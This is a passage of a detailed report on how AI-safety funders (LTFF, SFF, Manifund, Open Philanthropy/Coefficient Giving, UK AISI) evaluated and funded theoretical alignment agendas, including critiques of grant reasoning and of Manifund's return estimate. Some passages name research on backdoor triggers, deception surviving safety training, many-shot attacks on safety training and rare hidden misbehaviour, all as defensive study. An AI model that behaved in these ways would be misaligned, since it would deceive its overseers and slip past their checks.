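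In September 2022, LTFF made its largest confirmed grant to Wentworth, $180,000 for a year of research on "applications of natural abstraction". The two long critiques of Wentworth's work appeared six months later. The fund published no reasons for the grant, so outsiders can't tell whether its managers already knew about the weaknesses the critics would describe, or thought they didn't matter.

A secondary database lists two more grants, of $30,000 in 2019 and $200,000 in 2023. The funds' announcements from 2021 onwards don't confirm either figure. The 2023 grant isn't among those LTFF reported up to April 2023 or those SFF announced for the second half of that year. SFF did confirm $258,000 for Wentworth in 2025.

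### Grants to shard theory researchers

The LTFF had supported Turner since 2020, at first for research on why AI systems might seek power and how to stop them causing side effects. In April 2023 it approved $220,000 for a year of work on shard theory and the internal workings of systems trained by reinforcement learning. Habryka wrote the explanation for the grant and said that much the same reasoning applied to all of the fund's grants to Turner.

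Habryka disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research and wasn't very excited about shard theory, but he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years. Turner had done high-quality work within approaches that Habryka had expected to be fruitless, and had produced more insight than Habryka thought possible. Habryka wanted to reward this because researchers who show funders that they were partly wrong are more useful to them than researchers whose results they could have predicted.

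Habryka particularly liked Turner's recent work on steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. LTFF had given Turner and his team $115,411 for this work in March 2023. Habryka called it an obvious thing to try that might help, and wanted many more people to try such things. He thought Turner's earlier theorems about power-seeking were worth proving, but that their formal, academic presentation had repeatedly led people to overestimate what they showed.

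Habryka's support is good evidence about Turner because Habryka doubted his approach, but it is weak evidence for shard theory, which Habryka still doubted after funding it. Habryka also said he had no room to explain in detail how Turner's research had changed his mind, so readers can't check how much of the insight he admired concerned shards.

The LTFF made grants to two other shard theory researchers in the autumn of 2022 and published a one-line description of each grant. Logan Smith got $40,000 to spend six months studying how rewards form values. David Udell, who wrote *Shard Theory: An Overview*, got $100,000 for a year of conceptual research and explanatory writing with Turner's group.

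In the same sixteen months, LTFF also funded several critics of these agendas to do their own research. Charlie Steiner, who thought alignment by shard theory required steps nobody yet knew how to carry out, received $50,000. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who later found the error in Wentworth and Lorell's proof, received $40,000 and $11,000 respectively. Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000, although Habryka had engaged little with her central agenda and found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied instead on good references and her contributions to other people's discussions. The managers were evidently willing to fund able people on several sides of a dispute without deciding who was right.

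### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks a group of recommenders to estimate how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. According to SFF (2023), an algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, giving money to the applicant each one thinks would do the most good with it at that point. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates. The funders, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, decide how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

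A project can receive $200,000 if one recommender thinks its first $200,000 is the best use of money available, even if the other five think it is worthless. SFF intends this, saying that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders can publicly dissociate themselves from a grant, but nobody did in the second half of 2023.

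The two funds choose grants separately, but some of their money comes from the same source. LTFF received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF in 2021, and SFF recommended another $564,000 for it in late 2023. When both funds support a researcher, two groups have each approved a grant, but Tallinn may have helped pay for both.

### SFF's grants

Timaeus's reported $455,000 from SFF in 2023 combined two grants. SFF's recommenders allocated $426,000, the sixth-largest sum that Tallinn gave through the main SFF process in that round. Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also largely funded, had different recommenders and added $29,400. SFF listed both sums as general support. At least one recommender must have been enthusiastic about Timaeus, but SFF didn't say who or why. The reasons for Manifund's earlier grant to the same researchers are public.

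Lightspeed also gave $116,500 to "Shard Theory Model Internals", $50,900 to "Carroll Developmental Interpretability" and $10,800 to "Pope Alignment Research", which is presumably Quintin Pope's. SFF didn't explain in its announcement what any of these projects would do. LTFF had earlier paid Liam Carroll $8,000 to write introductory posts on singular learning theory. SFF itself gave $20,000 to the organisers of a summit on the theory.

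SFF's largest grant to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was $3,247,000, according to the list reproduced in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (Austin, 2023), but all of it was for the evaluations team that later became METR rather than for ARC's theoretical work. LTFF's closest grant to that work was $54,543 for a 2022 event where winners of ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge could meet established researchers. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, justified the grant by the winners' promise and the good record of such events, without assessing ARC's theory. Neither fund listed a grant for heuristic explanations in its announcements for 2022 to April 2023, late 2023 or 2025, though ARC may never have applied for one.

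By 2025 SFF had twelve recommenders in three tracks. It also used a "synthetic mean" recommender, which averaged everybody's estimates and made recommendations of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives these sums for natural abstractions and developmental interpretability:

| Recipient | Main track | Freedom track | Synthetic mean | Total |
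|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| Timaeus | $80,000 | $195,000 | $1,000 | $276,000 |

None of the three received money from the third track, which focused on fairness. Recommenders crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that SFF said the distinctions had become less meaningful.

Timaeus has the highest total, but $206,000 of it was a promise to match other donors' money. SFF's algorithm also raised the evaluations of applicants who accepted matching pledges, since each pledge could bring in outside money. Wentworth's money had no matching condition, and SFF awarded him $200,000 of it as an advance before the recommenders finished. The totals therefore don't show that the recommenders preferred Timaeus.

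The synthetic mean looks like a better guide to average opinion. It supplied about 10% of the money in the whole round, 12% of Wentworth's total, 17% of Lorell's and less than 1% of Timaeus's. The low share for Timaeus could mean that fewer recommenders believed in it, or that its supporters had already given it as much as the average recommender thought it could use well, and the published figures are consistent with both.

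Nate Soares, who had criticised Wentworth's theorems two years earlier, was one of the six recommenders in the main track. SFF doesn't publish individual recommendations, so it isn't clear whether he contributed to that track's $108,000 for Wentworth. Granted AI, a directory of grant opportunities, reports that SFF plans to announce its 2026 recommendations throughout the autumn.

### One recommender's notes

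SFF lets recommenders publish their own opinions, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter largely about AI, has done so at length. He was a recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025, most recently in the freedom track. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), he warns that the process is "highly time constrained". Although he worked well beyond the required hours in the last two rounds, he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

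He strongly recommends Timaeus to funders interested in research on the insides of neural networks. He cites its excellent advisers, evidence that it has influenced research at leading AI companies, and high praise from Hubinger, Wentworth and Kosoy. He thinks its work is solid, but adds that he is ["not so great at evaluating papers directly"]. He doesn't describe the evidence of influence or discuss whether singular learning theory explains real networks.

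Hubinger advises Timaeus and helped fund it, and Wentworth and Kosoy lead their own theoretical agendas, so Mowshowitz was mostly relaying the confidence of a small circle of theorists.

In a shorter entry on ARC, Mowshowitz calls it a safe choice for donors who want to support alignment research and have no particular person in mind. He cites its long record of good work and Paul Christiano's continued excitement about it in 2024. Christiano founded ARC, so his excitement isn't an outside opinion. Mowshowitz doesn't mention heuristic explanations or the objections to them.

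He also says that in 2024 he didn't look deeply into mainstream alignment research, partly because other donors could easily see its value and he expected them to pay for it. He might therefore have given little to a group whose research he liked because he thought the group would find money elsewhere. His published list has a different bias, because he silently leaves out organisations he considers a poor use of additional money.

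Mowshowitz makes a more general case for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. Hubinger had placed Wentworth in this field. Mowshowitz thinks such work will most likely not make enough progress to matter, but is still worth funding because few people do it and real progress would be extremely valuable. His main worry is that theorists will write papers that nobody reads or acts on. That section of his post has no entry for Wentworth, but it mostly covers organisations and small research groups, so little can be inferred from his absence.

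Like Hubinger, he believes in supporting good researchers without asking them to justify each project. He argues that people who must keep applying for money start choosing work that funders can easily understand, and that this has badly damaged academic science. Wentworth had made a similar complaint about academics who choose work that is easy to defend. Such funding protects unusual ideas from premature rejection, but it also lets a researcher receive several years of support before any funder publishes an assessment of whether the theory is true.

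## Manifund's public grant to developmental interpretability

Manifund publishes more about its grants than the Long-Term Future Fund or SFF does, including applications, funders' comments and grantees' progress reports. Developmental interpretability received its first research funding through Manifund in 2023, so anyone can compare what Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues promised with what they later reported and with Manifund's claims about the grant.

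### The proposal

Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden asked for money on Manifund to spend six months finding out whether their agenda was viable. They believed that phase transitions dominate training, but said the details were unclear. They planned to finish analyzing transitions in a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that must store more features than it has room for, and then do the same for induction heads. They also planned to look for transitions during the training of a range of models with known circuits, and check whether the structures that formed matched those circuits.

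The tests on known circuits could have been the most informative, because the team could have checked its answers against what was already known. But the applicants didn't say how many misses would count as failure, or how common transitions had to be. They promised a clear idea of whether the agenda "has legs", yet also wrote that they expected to "confirm" its viability.

They forecast that developmental interpretability would produce "concrete new techniques for AI alignment" within two years, by about the summer of 2025. They also expected that, if the six months went well, it would grow within a few years into a main branch of technical work on alignment. Part of the money would pay for a private assessment of whether the work could help people build more capable AI.

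### Why the regrantors paid

Evan Hubinger was the main funder. According to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, Rachel Weinberg was excited about the project and considered setting up a dominance assurance contract, in which the organiser pays donors a bonus if a project misses its funding target. Instead, she offered to add 10% to other people's regrants, and Hubinger accepted. The grant then stood at $112,000.

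Ryan Kidd added $20,000 and Marcus Abramovitch $10,000, bringing the total to $142,000. Richardson's (2025) review for Manifund, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, gives $143,200. Manifund later reported that the team raised $599,700 in total in 2023, which leaves $144,700 after subtracting SFF's $455,000. Rounding or a few small public donations could explain these differences, and $143,200 is the most exact total for the four regrantors.

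Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in MATS, which Kidd helps run. Kidd wrote that Hubinger had endorsed Hoogland's research at the time and evidently still did. Kidd was also impressed by how Hoogland handled criticism, and by a talk Murfet gave in Australia, where Kidd wanted to see an AI safety organisation. Hoogland had told him that one paper cost about $40,000, so Kidd gave enough for half a paper and invited other regrantors to fund the other half. He thought larger funders were reluctant or slow, and the team needed money within a week to hire another research assistant.

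Kidd had read several of the team's posts and watched several talks, but still felt he didn't entirely grasp the research direction. Abramovitch was blunter about singular learning theory, writing on his profile page, "I'm not equipped to judge." He also thought the team hadn't worked out what it would do if it succeeded. He gave money because he wanted a variety of approaches to interpretability, the researchers were cheap, and he rated Hoogland and van Wingerden highly. He disclosed that he might hire van Wingerden as a consultant.

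Richardson took the number of regrantors behind Timaeus as further evidence that several experts thought it worth funding, but this overstates how independent they were. Weinberg was matching Hubinger, Kidd cited Hubinger's endorsement, and Abramovitch said he couldn't assess the theory. Much of the case therefore rested on the judgment of Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland.

Manifund sees that relationship as an advantage. Richardson called it the "sweet spot for regranting" because it let donors use Hubinger's private knowledge. Manifund (2025) likewise prefers Hubinger's grants to his own mentees over grants to MATS, since mentees have less money and are less visible. But other donors can't easily check what a mentor knows. Kidd said Hoogland's time in his programme, MATS, was not a conflict of interest. When Kidd later funded an organisation involving another former participant, he acknowledged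 that funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve.

### What the team reported

By 2024 the team had founded Timaeus and was applying for more money. Its new application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, declared the first project a success. The researchers had finished the superposition analysis, confirmed transitions in the superposition model and in deep linear networks, and found stages in the training of a small language model that learns induction heads. They had therefore done most of what they planned on the two named cases. Their summary doesn't mention a comparison across many models with known circuits, or the private risk assessment.

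Timaeus had also revised its view of transitions. It now said that larger models don't go through the same sharp transitions as smaller ones, though the same theory applied to their gentler developmental stages. The researchers had set out to test an agenda built on phase transitions, and they declared it viable after this finding. Revising a hypothesis after testing it is normal, but the proposal had no failure condition, so it's hard to say what result would have led them to declare the agenda unviable.

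Richardson went further than Timaeus, writing in 2025 that the agenda's key insight about the existence and significance of phase transitions seemed to have been validated. But he said he wasn't well placed to judge the agenda's chances and called his post low-confidence, so his view adds little to the team's own account.

Whether the two-year forecast came true depends on what counts as an alignment technique. If a new way of measuring networks counts, the team's estimates of the learning coefficient qualified well before the deadline. Patterning, which changes what a model learns, is more clearly an alignment technique, but Wang and Murfet published it in 2026, after the two years were up. The forecast about becoming a main branch is vaguer still, though even 50 full-time workers, the top of Shallow Review's range, would be small for a main branch. But Adam Gleave, who runs the research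 organisation FAR.AI, credited Timaeus with helping to popularise the study of networks during training, and noted that researchers at EleutherAI had begun their own version.

### The follow-up grant

Timaeus asked for $670,000 to spend eight months applying its tools to immediate safety problems, and received $80,680, or about 12% of that.

Gleave was generally impressed by how quickly Timaeus had built a good team and produced research. But he hadn't evaluated the research in depth, didn't understand singular learning theory well enough to judge it, and asked other people not to defer to him. He was also sceptical of this kind of theory, having seen elegant approximations turn out not to explain much. One example was the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks with simpler mathematics. If singular learning theory was a dead end, he expected Timaeus to notice and move to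 something else. Gleave disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus and that Hoogland worked from an office his organisation ran.

In August 2026 Hoogland closed the project with a report on each of the four planned pieces of work.

| Planned work | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Build an evaluation that examines how a model computes, as well as how it behaves | Became a project called "singular psychometrics", which Timaeus didn't publish; some ideas went into a paper on compressibility |
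| Detect backdoors, or hidden triggers for bad behaviour | Timaeus built no detector; someone else completed a similar project with a related method |
| Study whether a bias towards simplicity lets deception survive safety training | The conceptual part became *You Are What You Eat*; the applied part continues in patterning |
| Study how prompts containing many examples can break safety training | Not done; Timaeus studied related questions in another project |

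Hoogland blamed the shortage of money and changes in priorities. Nobody should have expected all four projects on an eighth of the budget. The interim report is harder to excuse. In it, Hoogland said that the evaluation work was on track to finish by the end of March 2025 and that Timaeus had overcome the main obstacle, estimating learning coefficients in models with billions of parameters. Ji and colleagues later found serious problems with the standard procedure in a model of about that size. Hoogland promised a final update for April 2025, but it came sixteen months late. By then other researchers had independently taken up some of the project's key ideas, and Hoogland said this had made the project less valuable.

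This record is still more candid than those of most grants discussed so far. More than a year after the funded work had stopped, Hoogland listed what Timaeus had dropped.

### The 53-fold return

In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund (2026) then worked out what its regrantors would have gained if their grants had bought shares in a startup.

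Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023 to get about 53. Multiplying the regrantors' $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had ever regranted.

To convert donations into share prices, Manifund treated all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumed that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year. If $599,700 bought a fraction f of the organisation in 2023 and $32 million bought the same fraction in 2026, the organisation's value rose from $599,700/f to $32 million/f, an increase by a factor of 53 whatever f is.

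However, an early investor's stake grows by a smaller factor, because a startup issues new shares each time it raises money, and these reduce earlier investors' fraction of the company. If new shares make up a fraction f of the company after each of the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026, an investor from 2023 keeps (1 − f)³ of her original fraction. If f is 20%, which is ordinary for a startup, she keeps about half. The return then falls to 27-fold and the stake to about $3.9 million, which is less than the regranting budget. The stake covers the budget only if f is below about 12%.

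The 20% credit is also a guess. Manifund thought roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute, then lowered Timaeus's credit in case Geoffrey Irving, one of the founders, deserved a lot of it. With 50% credit, the same method gives a 133-fold return. With less than about 14%, the stake is worth less than the budget even before new shares dilute it.

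A bigger problem is that the size of a grant depends on what an organisation plans to spend. An investor buys part of a company's future profits, so the price she pays reflects what she thinks the company is worth. A donor pays for salaries and computers, so an organisation that plans to hire ten times as many people needs about ten times as much money, even if each dollar does no more good than before. A group that solved its problem for $600,000 and then closed would have a return of zero by Manifund's method. Total funding for AI safety also grew quickly in 2026, which would raise the apparent return on many early grants, regardless of what the researchers had found.

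In a later fundraising post, Manifund (2026) estimated a roughly tenfold return on its 2023 regrants to Apollo Research, which has grown to around forty people and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. It would be strange to conclude that a dollar given to Timaeus did five times as much good as one given to Apollo because Resolution later raised more money.

A large later grant is some evidence about the quality of the research, since the funder presumably looked at it. But Manifund believes that public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF, and Hoogland is "pretty sure" that Manifund's grant played a significant role. If the early endorsements helped bring in the later funding, that funding can't fully confirm that they were right.

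The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without the regrants. Hoogland said the regrants let the team start months earlier. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, though he didn't consider it guaranteed, and the team had already applied to SFF when it posted its proposal. So the regrantors mainly bought several months of earlier work by a few people, and some credibility. That could easily have been worth $143,000, but its value depends little on the size of Resolution's budget.

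Finally, Manifund picked this grant as an example after seeing how it turned out. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects. If each project had a 1% chance of later attracting an enormous grant, no matter who had chosen it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. One such success is therefore weak evidence that the regrantors choose well.

Manifund answers that giving is "hits-based", so a few successes can prove the programme's worth. It's true that if a single grant really had been worth as much as the whole budget, it wouldn't matter how the others turned out. Comparing one grant with the whole budget is even harsh on Manifund, because about $2 million of that budget went out after March 2025 and has had little time to produce successes. But the argument needs a sound measure of value, and it doesn't show that the next group of grants will contain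 another success. A better test would apply one measure, chosen in advance, to every regrant from 2023 and to similar grants that other funders made that year.

### Manifund's case for regranting

Manifund's broader argument, which doesn't depend on the figure of 53, compares charity donors with startup investors. Investors race to back promising companies, and those who choose well have more money to invest next time. Donors often wait in the hope that somebody else will pay. Abramovitch did a version of this after the Timaeus grant. When he heard that SFF had given the team about $500,000, he ruled out further Manifund grants to it for the time being.

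Manifund wants people who make good early donations to gain influence or money as a result. It also argues that regrantors act quickly and notice people whom large foundations miss, so many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. The Timaeus grant supports the claim that regrantors act quickly.

One reader of Manifund's calculation suggested a way to reward early donors. If someone gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of the larger grant would go back to the first donor. Small donors would no longer have a reason to avoid projects that a large funder might support. But they would be rewarded for predicting what Coefficient Giving likes, whether or not the research worked. A theorist whose ideas the largest funder disliked might find it even harder to raise money.

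Manifund already treats the grant as a track record. In *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), Manifund mentions Timaeus in support of all four original regrantors and proposes Hoogland as a regrantor too. It notes that Weinberg was Manifund's founding engineer and is married to Austin, one of the people who run Manifund. The grant is reasonable evidence that the four regrantors can spot a capable team early, but much weaker evidence that they can recognise a correct theory of neural networks, given what Kidd and Abramovitch wrote about their own understanding of this one.

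### The other three agendas

Manifund's record contains no comparable test of the other three agendas. None of the 146 regrants Manifund lists from April 2025 to June 2026 has natural abstractions, shard theory or heuristic explanations in its title. In 2023, Abramovitch and Hubinger supported a $30,000 project that combined steering vectors with brain-computer interfaces. Turner's team had also worked on steering vectors, but the project didn't test shard theory.

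The proposal closest to natural abstractions may be Thane Ruthenis's *Novel research agenda towards a comprehensive theory of interpretability*. He sought money for a general theory of how to understand networks and raised nothing, although the only commenter was "consistently impressed" by his contributions to LessWrong. Wentworth, Turner and ARC all had larger funders, so they may have had little reason to apply.

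## Grants from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy has published less about why it backed these agendas than Manifund's regrantors have. Its grant pages give an amount, a purpose and a sentence or two about the recipient. It said more in a 2025 request for proposals, where it indicated which of 21 kinds of technical research it most wanted to fund. In 2026, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it made its largest grant for technical AI safety to Resolution, the organisation that Timaeus was joining.

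### Grants to ARC and Timaeus

In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 in general support for ARC. It wrote only one sentence about the research, saying that ARC develops alignment strategies that industry can adopt today and that can scale to future systems. In November it added $1.25 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, which copies the funder's database. Open Philanthropy described ARC in nearly the same words for the second grant.

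Neither description mentions heuristic explanations, a problem ARC set out only that year. General support also let ARC spend the money on other work. Judging by the descriptions, the funder was attracted by methods that companies could use on existing systems. ARC's theory has not yet produced such methods, and the algorithm ARC published in 2026 works on untrained networks.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy's lead on technical AI safety published a long assessment of MIRI's theoretical work. He put the chance that the work would be very helpful at about 10%, explained his reservations, and said he preferred an approach that drew heavily on Paul Christiano's writing.

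The two grants to Timaeus came in January 2025 and totalled $1,557,000, more than two and a half times what Timaeus had raised in 2023. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* lists them as money for operating expenses. The stated reason is that Timaeus wants to use singular learning theory to understand how training data and architecture determine how a network generalises, which "could lead to valuable applications" in alignment. The funder didn't mention phase transitions, which Timaeus had started with and later played down, so it seems to have been paying for the revised agenda. The funder also didn't say whether anyone had checked the mathematics or compared the tools with simpler ones.

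Manifund reports that the funder made two grants to Timaeus in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. The smaller grant is close to the January total, but the larger one isn't confirmed on the funder's own page.

Open Philanthropy's list of grants for 2025 also includes theoretical work outside the four agendas. One grant went to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's group for research on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how much computation it takes to solve a problem. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* gives the amount as $1.65 million over three years.

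No later grant to ARC, and no grant for natural abstractions or shard theory, has come to light.

### What the 2025 request for proposals favoured

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months. It listed 21 research areas, marking eight that the funder was especially eager to support and three for which it set a high bar. The other ten were unmarked.

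Part of Open Philanthropy's reasoning resembles theorists' own case for their work. It expected many current safety methods to break down once AI systems could outsmart the people overseeing them, and thought that more durable methods would probably require a principled theory of how AI systems behave. It argued that engineers trust rockets and nuclear power plants because of validated theories, and would benefit from something similar for AI. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had made much the same argument, using steam engines as their example.

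Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide for applicants, shows where the four agendas came in.

| Research area | Mark | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| White-box estimation of rare misbehavior | Star | Builds on ARC's work on low probabilities |
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Includes ARC's activation extrapolation, and steering of the kind Turner worked on |
| Toy models for interpretability | None | Includes a hypothesis about understanding and proof length, partly from ARC's Jacob Hilton |
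| Theoretical study of inductive biases | None | Names singular learning theory and cites Hoogland's work |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | Dagger | Includes foundational research on agency, the field closest to natural abstractions |

Open Philanthropy favoured ARC's problem most. Its guide takes the definition of the rare-misbehaviour problem from ARC's 2024 paper, invites new methods for that paper's benchmarks, and calls the area a favourite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. Activation extrapolation had performed worse than importance sampling in ARC's experiments, as the guide acknowledges in another entry, but Open Philanthropy was nevertheless more excited about improving extrapolation. Like ARC, it reasoned that a search for inputs may never find some triggers.

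Open Philanthropy preferred tests in which brute-force sampling could establish the true probability. Such a test can check an estimate, but it shows why extrapolation is needed only if a clever search, such as importance sampling, also fails. Suppose a trigger fires on one random input in a million and gives no hint when an input comes close. A billion random samples would hit the trigger about a thousand times, but a search would have nothing to guide it. A method that correctly estimated the probability from the network's internals would then have done something importance sampling couldn't.

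Applicants could work on this problem without believing that every behaviour of a network has an explanation, so the star is not an endorsement of ARC's larger plan, which Matolcsi doubted. The entry on toy models, also limited, proposes that researchers work out completely how some small networks compute their answers, then test whether understanding a network in more detail permits a shorter proof of how it behaves. A positive result would give researchers a way to score explanations, which ARC's plan needs, but wouldn't show that a search could find explanations for a large network.

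Singular learning theory appears under inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one solution when several fit the data. One suggested project was to investigate how deep learning differs from the idealised limits described by singular learning theory, the neural tangent kernel and certain equations for random processes. Open Philanthropy was therefore asking for research on the gap between theorems about a limit and the networks people train, which Skalse, Vaintrob and others had pointed to. It also wanted two kinds of research close to what Timaeus does, tracking how new structure develops during training and building toy models in which complicated structures form through a series of small steps.

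Open Philanthropy set strict conditions for this area. It thought that experiments were usually a more sensible way than mathematics to answer questions about today's language models, except for questions that no experiment can settle, such as what a model would do on every possible input. Theorists had to avoid assumptions that would fail in realistic cases, and check that real networks didn't commonly violate their claims. Anyone explaining why networks generalise so well was also supposed to discuss what is special about real-world data. Murfet and Skalse had ended up agreeing that singular learning theory was far from explaining this.

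The same entry covers shard theory's central question of when models are likely to optimise directly for reward. Open Philanthropy treated this as an open problem and didn't adopt Turner's answer. Steering vectors, the part of Turner's work that Habryka had liked, fell under a starred area, but researchers had to compare them with the strongest alternatives, such as prompting a model or training it further. Open Philanthropy also welcomed studies of why such techniques fail.

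Natural abstractions would have had the hardest time getting a grant. Foundational research on agency was marked with a dagger, and Open Philanthropy warned that the topic had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It said progress on agency had been extremely difficult and mostly unconnected to real AI systems, and it asked for experiments wherever possible. An applicant with an entirely new theory could apply under the moonshots area, which also had a dagger. For moonshots, Open Philanthropy expected to consider planning grants of three to six months, so that applicants could develop their proposals before asking for more.

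Wentworth does appear in the guide, as an example of somebody who writes useful critiques of other people's agendas.

Open Philanthropy said it might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals in the areas with daggers. It also said that the whole list was biased towards what its evaluators knew, and that it didn't claim to have picked the most important topics. A dagger therefore partly reflects how hard Open Philanthropy found an area to judge. The Long-Term Future Fund had avoided this problem in 2021 by relying on MIRI's researchers.

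### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. It offered grants of up to £1 million and invited research from fields including learning theory and information theory. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applications. By then the project had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

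Staff first assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Shortlisted applicants could then refine their proposals with an assigned research sponsor, according to *The Alignment Project* by DSIT, the government department that runs the application portal. Expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the final versions. This process is more thorough than any that the other funders in this report have described. Since applicants had help before the last stage, it isn't surprising that three in five shortlisted applicants succeeded.

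The announcement lists learning theory among the fields that received grants, but it describes only three of the 60 projects, and none of those belongs to the four agendas. One, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, has aims close to those of developmental interpretability. They are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Current optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new one is supposed to follow a known probability distribution, and the researchers will test whether that lets them steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones".

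Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had used singular learning theory to argue that training might settle on a simple, misaligned solution. UK AISI evidently considered this danger worth studying. But the grant doesn't settle whether the theory is right, because a different optimiser could be useful whether or not the learning coefficient describes ordinary training well.

### The grant to Resolution

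In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and two colleagues from its alignment team launched a nonprofit called Sequent with Murfet, Hoogland and two others from Timaeus. Two weeks later Irving wrote in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that they had renamed it Resolution because a startup already had the name Sequent.

Coefficient Giving's grant followed in July. Resolution describes it as a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. The base includes a small budget for regrants to outside alignment research and shared infrastructure. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. In its 2025 request for proposals, the funder had aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal, for grants typically no larger than $5 million.

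If Resolution receives all of the money, it will get four times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on all 21 research areas in 2025. That is also more than four times the $36 million that Redwood Research, which works on AI control, received from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Smith (2026) reports the Redwood figure in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

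Resolution bases its case on automation. Its founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to give anyone confidence in advance that it will be safe. They also think AI models have recently become good enough to run experiments and do some real mathematics. They cite the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem that frontier models had recently helped disprove. A lab full of AI researchers could produce far more results than people can check, so somebody has to separate real from apparent progress. The founders argue that theory helps because a false result would have to pass both mathematical and experimental checks.

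A made-up example shows how much a second check could help. Suppose one in 100 results is sound, and that all the sound results pass an experimental test, along with 5% of the unsound ones. Only about 17% of the results that pass will be sound. If a theoretical check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the experiment's, about 80% of the results that pass both will be sound. The gain is smaller if the two checks tend to miss the same errors.

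The history of natural abstractions gives reason for caution about this argument. A theoretical check caught the mistake in Wentworth and Lorell's proof. But Soares's objection to Wentworth's earlier theorem concerned its relevance to real concepts, not its truth, so an automated proof checker would not have revealed it. Resolution's founders know about this problem and write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that their own proofs will concern toy cases, and that AI models don't yet have the judgment of the best human researchers. They plan to leave those choices largely to people.

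The founders also give reasons for putting everyone in one organisation. AI companies may refuse to share their most capable models with groups that can't protect them, and a large organisation can more easily afford good security. The founders also expect different theories to fill one another's gaps. They say singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but it can't show what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, could provide that aim. In one such method, two AI systems debate in front of a judge. Proving that the best debate strategies are honest doesn't help if ordinary training never reaches them, and a theory of learning might show whether it does.

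Coefficient Giving's staff have published little about why they accepted this case. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, the chief executive, on the grant's size ("our biggest AI technical safety grant yet"). When Smith interviewed him some weeks later, Berger gave general reasons for funding AI safety that apply equally well to Redwood's experiments: governments move slowly, people don't necessarily want companies to regulate themselves, and a low probability of a very large outcome can justify attention.

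The shortage of people who can assess grants may be part of the explanation. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. One grant of $160 million takes far less staff time than a hundred grants of $1.6 million. Resolution's founders had cited a "larger single target for funding" as one advantage of a big organisation. Making large grants is a sensible way to spend money quickly, but it favours researchers who are willing and able to build something large over theorists who work alone.

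### Doubts about Resolution

The founders themselves raised some of the most serious doubts. They aren't confident that automated research will work in time, even if the AI systems doing it are honest, because mistakes of judgment can be very hard to notice. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues. They also acknowledge that they may take experienced researchers away from other new groups, and that they don't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. That hiring plan could hurt theoretical work in particular, since several of the people behind these agendas began with small grants or as somebody's student.

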